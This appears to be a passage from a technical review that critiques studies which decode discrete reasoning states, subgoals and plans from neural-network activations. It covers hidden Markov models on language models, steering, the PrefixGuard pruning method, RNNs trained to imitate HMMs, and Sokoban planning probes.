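Harrasse and colleagues also applied each network's switching model to its partner's activations. Replacing the reasoning network's model with the base network's lowered the fit by 25.1% on average, while the reverse replacement lowered it by 17.4%. They conclude that training adds organisation that the base network's model does not capture. But the average loss of $R^2$ was almost the same in both directions (0.097 and 0.096), and the percentages differ mainly because the reasoning networks had lower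 scores to begin with.

### What the four controls exclude

Reasoning models solve more problems, so differences in correctness might have explained the result. Harrasse and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on GSM8K problems that both networks solved, with $K$ fixed at five. Mean phase length rose from 2.18 sentences to 4.73 in Qwen-1.5B (1,065 problems) and from 2.86 to 8.65 in Qwen-14B (1,116 problems). Self-transition probabilities rose from 0.56 to 0.69 and from 0.71 to 0.90, respectively. This is good evidence that correctness alone does not explain the difference.

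They next shuffled the sentences within each answer without changing the embeddings. In the reasoning version of Qwen-14B on GSM8K, the mean phase fell from 7.98 sentences to 3.04. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, the reasoning models' advantage in phase length was larger with the true order than with the shuffled one. The difference therefore depends at least partly on order, although a drift would also produce this result. In the Llama base model on MATH-500, the mean phase fell only from 3.91 to 3.71. Phases stay long after a shuffle if each answer stays in its own part of the space, so much of the persistence in this case seems to reflect differences between answers rather than stages of reasoning.

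After shuffling, the switching model did worse than a single linear rule, by 0.047 to 0.437 in $R^2$. This counts against the simplest form of leakage, because if the target had been used to pick its own regime, the model would have gained on shuffled data too. But a forecast that averages over possible regimes should roughly match a single rule on such data. The large losses suggest that the score used one decoded label at each step, so they may reflect the scoring method more than the networks. Smoothing could still leak information in the true order, because when a regime persists, the next vector helps identify the current label.

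To test the encoder, Harrasse and colleagues trained it on pairs of random non-adjacent sentences from the same answer instead of neighbouring ones. With $K=5$, the reasoning model still had higher $p_{\text{stay}}$ and TVD in all 12 settings. In the base models, $p_{\text{stay}}$ fell in nine settings, including a drop from 0.74 to 0.50 for Qwen-14B on GSM8K. The average fall was 0.08 in the base models and 0.03 in the reasoning models. Training on neighbouring sentences therefore added persistence, but it did not create the difference between the reasoning and base models, and in most settings it made that difference smaller.

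The random pairs still came from the same answer, so they favor an encoder that places all the sentences of one answer together, which also produces long phases. PCA is a cleaner test because it uses no pairs. Harrasse and colleagues found much less persistent and more fragmented states when they used PCA with a switching model, but they report that the difference between base and reasoning models broadly remained. That difference therefore looks more robust than the long phases.

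They argue that CEBRA is the better encoder when it separates the regimes well enough. But the argument compares upper bounds on the two prediction errors, and a smaller upper bound does not guarantee a smaller error. Their condition for preferring CEBRA held in only 16 of 24 reasoning cases and 4 of 16 base cases.

*Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) also reports readable states that depended on the encoder's training objective. It uses an encoder trained for prediction, groups the encoder's outputs into 64 clusters and merges these into 12. The merged clusters followed readable phases of mathematical reasoning, whereas clusters made from the baseline representations switched at seemingly arbitrary words.

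In the last control, Harrasse and colleagues varied what they call a persistence prior. Across strengths $\kappa$ of 0, 0.1, 1 and 5, the effective number of states changed by at most 0.10, and TVD and the spectral gap changed by less than 0.01. The result at $\kappa=0$ shows that this prior did not create the states. But the prior adds the same pseudo-count to every transition, so increasing $\kappa$ slightly shortens long phases instead of lengthening them. For example, if there are five states and 80% of the 5,000 transitions from one state lead back to it, $\kappa=5$ lowers the probability of staying from 0.8 to only 0.797. The control did not vary stickiness or the fitted transition matrix's influence on decoding. Decoding again with all transitions equally probable would test that influence.

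### Longer answers and shorter steps

None of the four controls matches answer length, and models trained to reason usually write much longer answers. Suppose a base model writes 5 sentences per GSM8K problem and a reasoning model writes 40. The 7,473 problems then provide about 37,000 vectors from the base model and 299,000 from the reasoning model. If a fifth regime improves the log-likelihood by 0.01 nats per sentence in ten dimensions, the total gain exceeds BIC's penalty only above about 100,000 observations, so BIC would favor adding the regime for the reasoning model only.

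Answer length also affects mean phase length. With a self-transition probability of 0.9, a 4-sentence answer has 1.3 phases on average and a 40-sentence answer has 4.9. Dividing sentences by phases gives mean phase lengths of 3.1 and 8.2 sentences, a difference much like the one between the Qwen-14B networks in the control for correctness. This effect does not explain the change in self-transition probability from 0.71 to 0.90 in the same control.

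The amount of reasoning in each sentence might explain the difference in persistence. If a reasoning model spreads the same work over more sentences, its activations change less from one sentence to the next. For example, the sign of an AR(1) process with a coefficient of 0.8 has a $p_{\text{stay}}$ of 0.80. Sampling the same process twice as often raises $p_{\text{stay}}$ to 0.85, and sampling it four times as often raises it to 0.89. Comparing persistence per hundred words as well as per sentence would help to test this explanation.

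Fixing $K$ at five prevents BIC from selecting more states for longer answers. With this change, $p_{\text{stay}}$ was higher in the reasoning model in all 12 settings, by 0.15 on average. But BIC had found an average of only 2.6 and 3.0 effective states in the two smaller Qwen base models. Fitting five states to those models may produce clone states, which can lower persistence. The Llama-8B pair is the most convincing because both models had about 4.6 states, and $p_{\text{stay}}$ was still higher in the reasoning model (0.82, compared with 0.70 in the base model), though differences in sentence length might account for some of the increase.

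### Tests of the Markov property and the labels

Harrasse and colleagues apply the Chapman-Kolmogorov test to labels decoded from reasoning models and find that the errors are usually smaller than for randomly reordered labels. But a randomly reordered sequence has no memory, so it is also a Markov chain, and any error it shows comes from sampling. Their score also divides the error by the size of the two-step transition matrix, which lowers the score for persistent states because their matrix is larger. For five equally common states with a self-transition probability of 0.8 and no preferred order, the size is 1.5, compared with 1.0 for independent labels. Labels decoded from a drifting series would be a more demanding comparison.

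They also compare first-order and second-order chains using BIC, which usually favors the first-order chain. But with five states, the second-order chain has 80 more parameters. The signs of an AR(1) process with a coefficient of 0.9 are not first-order Markov, yet knowing one more past sign improves prediction by only 0.015 nats per step. With an improvement that small, BIC would favor a chain with 80 more parameters only if there were at least about 27,000 transitions.

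Harrasse and colleagues run a state-swap test, which keeps the fitted rules but randomly reassigns them to the decoded labels. Prediction becomes much worse, and they conclude that the regimes are genuinely distinct. But prediction would worsen with almost any fitted mixture, because the fitting algorithm chose each rule for the steps that carry its label. Such a drop occurs even when the data are white noise split into positive and negative values.

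The text provides better evidence that the labels carry information. Harrasse and colleagues had another language model label each GSM8K sentence with a stage of reasoning. In Qwen-1.5B, one regime contained 78% of the sentences that expressed uncertainty and 68% of those that checked earlier work. The strength of this evidence depends on that regime's share of all sentences, which should be reported with these figures. Running the same analysis on a base model as it reads the reasoning model's answers would show whether the association is specific to the reasoning model. Splitting a continuous measure of uncertainty at a threshold could also produce this association.

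### Steering with and without states

Harrasse and colleagues then tried to transfer the reasoning model's dynamics to its base model. Every 20 tokens, they found the reasoning model's regime closest to the base model's current activation, looked up the most probable next regime, and pushed the activation in a direction that favoured that next regime. They tested this on problems that the base model had answered wrongly in all eight sampled attempts. With steering, at least one of eight new answers was correct for 60% of 50 GSM8K problems in Qwen-1.5B and 46% of 30 in Llama-8B. The other four results ranged from 22% to 33%.

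They give the unsteered baseline as zero because they selected problems that the unsteered model had failed eight times. New unsteered samples would probably have solved some of them. A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails eight times in a row 43% of the time, but it has a 57% chance of succeeding at least once in eight further attempts. If the chance of success were spread evenly from 0 to 1 across all problems, eight new unsteered samples would solve $1-9/17$, or 47%, of those with eight failures. The actual baseline depends on how difficult the problems are, so the researchers would need to measure it by sampling the unsteered model again.

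The steering rule may also do little to promote transitions. The most probable next regime is the current one whenever its self-transition probability exceeds 0.5, and this probability averages about 0.8 in the reasoning models. So the method usually pushes the activation further in a direction typical of its current regime. The push has a fixed length for all but very small activation vectors, so even a tiny difference between the predictions produces a full-sized one.

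Steering without discrete states can have large effects. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports that adding trained vectors to a network's layers can match the performance of fully reinforcement-trained models on standard mathematics tests. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), a single vector at one layer often recovered much of the gain from full training. At the last layer, the vector worked mainly by making opening words such as "To" and "Step" more likely, and starting the answer with such words recovered about three quarters of the vector's gain. Harrasse and colleagues also intervened at what they describe as final layers, so their method might work similarly.

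The result of a steering experiment also depends on which model is steered. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) found that steering vectors from either a base model or a reasoning model made the reasoning model reconsider earlier steps, but did not have this effect on the base model.

Another control would therefore push the same base model at the same layer, as often and as strongly, but always in one trained direction. Pushing in a random direction instead would test whether any disturbance helps. If the regime-based method solved clearly more problems than both controls, the regimes would be improving the intervention.

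### Pruning unpromising answers

Harrasse and colleagues also used the regimes to choose between partly written answers. Their method, PrefixGuard, generates four beginnings of an answer, each up to a quarter of the token budget, and scores them using the encoder, the transition matrix and the time spent in regimes associated with wrong answers. It continues the one with the highest score, generates more answers and selects a final answer with another fixed score. They compared it with self-consistency, which takes the most common answer from several attempts.

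PrefixGuard was more accurate in 11 of 12 settings, with an average gain of 4.5 percentage points and a maximum of 12.5. It was 2.1 points less accurate in the other setting. The gain exceeded both methods' reported standard deviations in only three settings, and self-consistency had a standard deviation of 21.7 in the setting with the 12.5-point gain. Still, 11 improvements out of 12 would be unlikely if PrefixGuard had no effect, even allowing for some dependence between settings that use the same model.

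The reported comparison does not isolate the contribution of the regimes, which are only one part of the method. The regimes could also be useful even if the activations have no discrete states. If the chance of a wrong answer rises smoothly along some direction in the activations, dividing that direction into five bands preserves most of the information. The classifier in *Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) detects valid reasoning from continuous changes between layers, without regimes. Replacing PrefixGuard's regime values with a continuous score trained on the same correct and incorrect answers would show whether the division into regimes helps.

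Neither study appears to have an independent replication or a published critique yet. Harrasse and colleagues have released their code, so other researchers could rerun it on answers of equal length and on simulated drift. Carson and Reisizadeh released only aggregate statistics, because they feared people could use the fitted models to search for ways to manipulate language models.

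## Tests on networks whose states or subgoals are known

Rerunning a pipeline on simulated drift measures how often it reports states that don't exist. A pipeline that never reported any states would pass that test, so the researcher also has to check that it detects real ones.

### Positive and negative controls

A positive control is a network whose task has known states, and a negative control is a matching network whose task has none. A useful readout finds the states in the positive control and finds none in the negative control.

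The two networks need to be closely matched. Suppose two copies of the same recurrent network are trained to estimate a hidden signal from noisy readings. In one task, the signal switches between +1 and −1 with probability 0.1 at each step. In the other, it follows an AR(1) process with a coefficient of 0.8 and a variance of 1. Both signals have a correlation of $0.8^k$ between values $k$ steps apart. If the readout yields states only in the first network, the reason can't be that one signal changes more slowly than the other.

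An ordinary HMM always returns states, so the researcher has to define what counts as finding none before running the controls, for example phases no longer than those in surrogate data. The success rates on networks with and without states then determine how much a report of states should raise the odds that they exist. If the pipeline reports states in 90% of the networks that have them and 30% of those that don't, a report triples the odds. Estimating these rates takes many networks. If ten negative controls produce no false alarms, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. With 60, the upper limit falls to 5%.

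The states of the network may differ from the known states of the task. In the switching task, the best estimate depends on the probability that the signal is currently +1. If the readings are clear, this probability is nearly always close to 0 or 1, and the activations will probably form two groups. If the readings are poor, as in Bechhoefer's toy model, the probability takes many intermediate values, and a network could do the task as well as possible without having two discrete states.

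Simulated recordings avoid this problem because the researcher builds the hidden process. *Expressive architectures enhance interpretability of dynamics-based neural population models* (2022) uses chaotic systems with 3 or 10 variables, observed through the simulated spikes of 10 or 100 neurons. *Expressive dynamics models with nonlinear injective readouts enable reliable recovery* (2023) counts a model as interpretable only if it recovers both the hidden dynamics and how they determine the neurons' activity. These chaotic systems vary continuously, so the same data could serve as negative controls for a discrete-state model. But success on simulated data doesn't guarantee that a readout will work on a trained network, whose activations may be organised differently.

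### Recurrent networks trained to imitate HMMs

Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, trained networks on tasks with known states and then worked out how they operated. Each network produced a sequence of three possible symbols by the rule

$$h_t=\text{ReLU}(W h_{t-1}+V x_t),\qquad y_t=A h_t,$$

where $h_t$ holds the activations, $x_t$ is fresh Gaussian noise, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The outputs $y_t$ set the probabilities of the three symbols. The noise was the network's only input, and it had to turn that noise into sequences resembling the output of a particular HMM.

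A random sequence has no correct symbol at each step, so training compared large batches of the network's sequences with batches from the HMM. The loss, the Sinkhorn divergence, measures roughly how much the generated sequences would have to change to match those from the HMM. The HMMs included chains of two to five states, a three-state model in which any state could follow any other, and a four-state loop. The trained networks reproduced how often each symbol occurred and how often one followed another.

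Torre and colleagues found only one resting point in the network for the two-state HMM. Without noise, the activity settled at this point from every random start. With noise, it went round a closed orbit in one direction, moving slowly through two regions and quickly between them. We might have expected two resting points instead, with noise occasionally knocking the activity from one to the other.

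They divided the orbit according to how long it took, on average, for the most probable symbol to change:

- In **clusters**, this took more than 8 steps. Copies of the network started from the same point drifted apart if they received different noise, and only some of them left.
- In **kick-zones**, it took 2 to 8 steps. Here the activity had a few unstable directions, so a small push could send it out of the cluster.
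- In **transitions**, it took fewer than 2 steps. Copies followed nearly the same path to the next cluster, whatever noise they received.

The researchers chose the limits of 2 and 8 steps, but other measurements support the division. For instance, the number of unstable directions was highest in the kick-zones and lowest in the clusters.

In the two-state network, two groups of three "kick neurons" started the transitions. When the network's activity was in a cluster, their input was strongly negative, so the ReLU kept them silent. In a kick-zone, their input was close to zero, and a little noise could switch them on. When Torre and colleagues silenced these neurons, the activity stayed in its cluster. Changing neurons outside the circuit that drives the kick neurons left the switching intact.

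Discrete outputs can therefore come from continuous internal dynamics. The symbol probabilities depend on where the activity is on the orbit, and they change little while it stays in a cluster. When the activity crosses between clusters, the probabilities change within a few steps, so the output looks as if it came from two states, although the activity passes through every point in between.

Torre and colleagues did not fit an HMM to the activations. If they had fitted one with two states, the states would probably have matched the two clusters, which would fairly describe where the activity is most of the time. Choosing the number of states by BIC might have added states for the kick-zones and crossings, as it did for the smooth passage between the two wells in Schweiger and colleagues' study.

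The longer chains are a poor test of whether a readout counts states correctly. Networks trained on them formed no extra slow regions, and instead changed how the outputs depended on the position in the orbit. If a readout found two states in the network trained on the five-state HMM, that count would be wrong for the HMM but arguably right for the activations. The lack of extra slow regions is less surprising given how briefly the extra states last. By the formula that defines the chains, a middle state of the five-state HMM has a self-transition probability of only 0.05, so an average visit lasts 1.06 steps.

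The networks may not be Markov either. Torre and colleagues describe the switching as quasi-periodic, but phase lengths in the two-state HMM vary widely. It switches with probability 0.05 at each step, so phases last 20 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 19.5. None of their four performance measures directly tests phase lengths, so a network could score well even if its phases were too regular.

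They also did not train a matching network without discrete states as a negative control. They could have done this by training the same network, with the same loss, on a source whose symbol probabilities drift smoothly.

### What a subgoal has to do

Researchers sometimes call a decoded segment a subgoal, which is a stronger claim than calling it a state. A subgoal has to predict what the network will do later, from many different starting points, and changing it has to redirect the behaviour. If $z$ is the decoded variable, $g$ is an outcome such as reaching a red door, and $x$ is the current situation, then

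$$P(\text{reach } g\mid z=g,\,x)>P(\text{reach } g\mid x),$$

$$P(\text{reach } g\mid \text{do}(z=g),\,x)>P(\text{reach } g\mid x),$$

where $\text{do}(z=g)$ means that the researcher sets $z$ to $g$ by altering the activations. Both should hold for a wide range of situations, including some in which the network would normally do something else.

A signal that only tracks position in the sequence can predict an agent's subgoal without representing it. If an agent in every recording walks to the red door during steps 1 to 10 and to the blue door during steps 11 to 20, a step counter predicts the destination perfectly. If the order and timing varied across recordings, the counter's predictions would be less accurate.

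Surface wording can do the same in a language model. The phrase "let me check" usually comes before a check, so an activation that responds to the phrase will predict the sentences that follow. It may even appear to pass the intervention test, because making the phrase more likely also makes a check more likely. Similarly, supplying an opening word recovered most of the benefit of one steering vector in reasoning models. A researcher can test for this by rewording the text while keeping the plan the same, or by inserting the phrase where no check is due.

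A smooth measure of progress is harder to tell from a subgoal. Suppose an agent always starts 30 metres east of a target and walks straight to it, one metre per step, and one unit in its network encodes the remaining distance. A three-state model divides the walk into stages of ten steps each. The label stays the same in 27 of the 29 transitions between consecutive steps, so $p_{\text{stay}}$ is 0.93. The stages account for 89% of the variance in distance and always come in the same order. A researcher could easily name them "setting off", "travelling" and "arriving".

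The labels also predict behaviour, since an agent in the last stage always arrives within ten steps. Changing the unit may affect behaviour too. If the agent stops when the unit reaches zero, setting it to zero will halt the walk.

Two further tests show that the stages are not subgoals. In the first, the agent starts 30 metres north of the target and walks straight to it. If it were heading for the points where the stages end, 20 and 10 metres east of the target, it would walk $\sqrt{30^2+20^2}=36$ metres to the first point and 20 more to the target, or 56 in all. In the second, the researcher waits until the agent is 5 metres from the target and sets the unit to 15, a value from the middle stage. The agent keeps walking in the same direction, though it may overshoot the target. If the middle stage meant "go to the point 10 metres east", the agent would turn round.

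### A controller that learns when to switch

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues looked for subgoals in small sequence models trained on the behaviour of agents whose subgoals were known. The agents had to step on coloured cells in a set order, either by moving around a grid or by controlling the joints of a simulated four-legged robot, the ant. A transformer learned to predict the agents' actions on the grid, and a recurrent model did the same for the ant. Neither model received rewards or subgoal labels.

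The researchers then froze the model and added a second network, the metacontroller, which alters the residual stream at a middle layer:

$$z_t=\beta_t\tilde z_t+(1-\beta_t)z_{t-1},\qquad e_t\leftarrow e_t+U(z_t)\,e_t.$$

At each step it computes a candidate code $\tilde z_t$. The gate $\beta_t$ lies between 0 (keep the old code) and 1 (replace it with the candidate). The resulting code $z_t$ determines a matrix $U$, which changes the activation vector $e_t$.

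Training minimises the sum over time steps of

$$-\ln p(a_t)+\alpha\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\mathcal N(\mu_t,\Sigma_t)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big),$$

where $a_t$ is the agent's next action and $\mathcal N(\mu_t,\Sigma_t)$ is the distribution from which the metacontroller draws its proposal. The left-hand term rewards accurate prediction. The other charges for information, because a proposal can carry information about the agent's behaviour only if its distribution departs from a standard Gaussian.

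This objective favours rare switching, although it doesn't penalise switching directly. Specifying one of four equally likely subgoals takes $\ln 4$, or 1.4 nats. If the gate holds the code for 20 steps, this amount counts only once, because the unused proposals can match the standard Gaussian and add nothing. Sending the subgoal again at every step would add up to about 28 nats. The long phases are therefore partly a product of the readout, and Kobayashi and colleagues credit the limit on information with encouraging sparse switching. CompILE, an earlier method that they used for comparison, assumes much more, including a typical switching rate and a maximum number of segments.

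The timing of the switches is better evidence than their rarity. In the example trajectories, the gate stayed near 0 and rose to about 1 when the agent changed subgoal, and Kobayashi and colleagues describe the segmentation as "essentially perfect". When they compared values of $\alpha$, they judged by hand whether the switches aligned with the subgoals. A score with a chance baseline would make the claim easier to assess. With two subgoal changes in a 50-step episode, for example, a switch at a random time has a 20% chance of falling within two steps of one of them.

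The gate could also switch at the correct moments by detecting a visible event. The ant changes subgoal whenever it steps on the right colour, so detecting coloured cells would be enough. On the grid, each subgoal is a fixed pair of colours, so detecting the second colour of each pair would work equally well.

The most informative ablation kept the gate and the objective unchanged but trained the sequence model together with the metacontroller instead of freezing it. For most values of $\alpha$, the gate then opened only once, at the very start. The metacontroller has access to the whole sequence during training, including future steps, so it could probably put the entire plan into one code for the sequence model to carry out. The gate and the information penalty are therefore not enough to produce subgoal-aligned switches, which also depend on what the frozen model had learned. The task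 still had subgoals, so this was not a negative control, and Kobayashi and colleagues did not run one. The agent that walks steadily to a single target would be suitable for that test.

To test what the codes do, they let the ant move under randomly drawn codes and kept the codes that were active when it reached a given colour. They then inserted these codes in new layouts at an arbitrary moment. The proportion of runs in which the ant reached the intended colour rose from 23% to 36%. For a pair of colours that never occurred in that order in training, it rose from 10% to 24%. Because the codes were drawn at random, information about the future cannot explain the improvement. The codes meet both parts of the definition of a subgoal to some extent, although the ant still missed the intended colour in most runs. Inserting codes for the other colours would show how much of the improvement is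 specific to the code.

An experiment that used the true subgoal labels gave stronger results. Kobayashi and colleagues trained one controller for each subgoal and switched the controllers on in the required order. The models then completed longer tasks, with subgoals in new orders, at a high success rate. The controllers worked best in the middle of the network, although a linear probe could decode the subgoal from the middle layers through to the last. A state model fitted to a late layer could therefore identify subgoals accurately from activations that have little effect on behaviour when changed.

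### Redirecting plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes onto targets, and a wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network that learned the game by trial and error. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square on the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if at all, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions map the agent's future route.

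The probes were far more accurate when given the network's activations than when given the board. This shows that the network had computed something about its future moves. But the board already contains everything needed to work out a good route, so the interventions are more informative than this comparison.

Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's "never" vector to squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one, then counted how often the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random vectors of similar length.

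| Layer | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors also worked about 30% of the time in most cases, and the results varied widely among the five sets tried. A success rate of 56% is therefore much weaker evidence than it would be if random vectors never worked. The results for the agent's route are convincing at every layer.

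In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the decoded plan changed along with the behaviour, even though they had altered only the short route and the first square of the long one. This is evidence against the possibility that the "never" vectors acted like imaginary walls, which even an agent without a plan would walk around.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined a network with the same design and found the plan in individual channels of its memory, without using probes. Erasing what 59 of these channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the solve rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to a random 37 of those 59 lowered it by 41.3%, while erasing the 37 channels that did not hold the plan lowered it by 10.5%.

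Some of the channels store moves that are many steps away. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, the network can store the later move in one channel while another still holds the earlier move. An HMM that gives each time step a single label is badly suited to such a plan. It might find one phase for each box, and the researcher would not learn that the network already held the second box's route while the agent was pushing the first.
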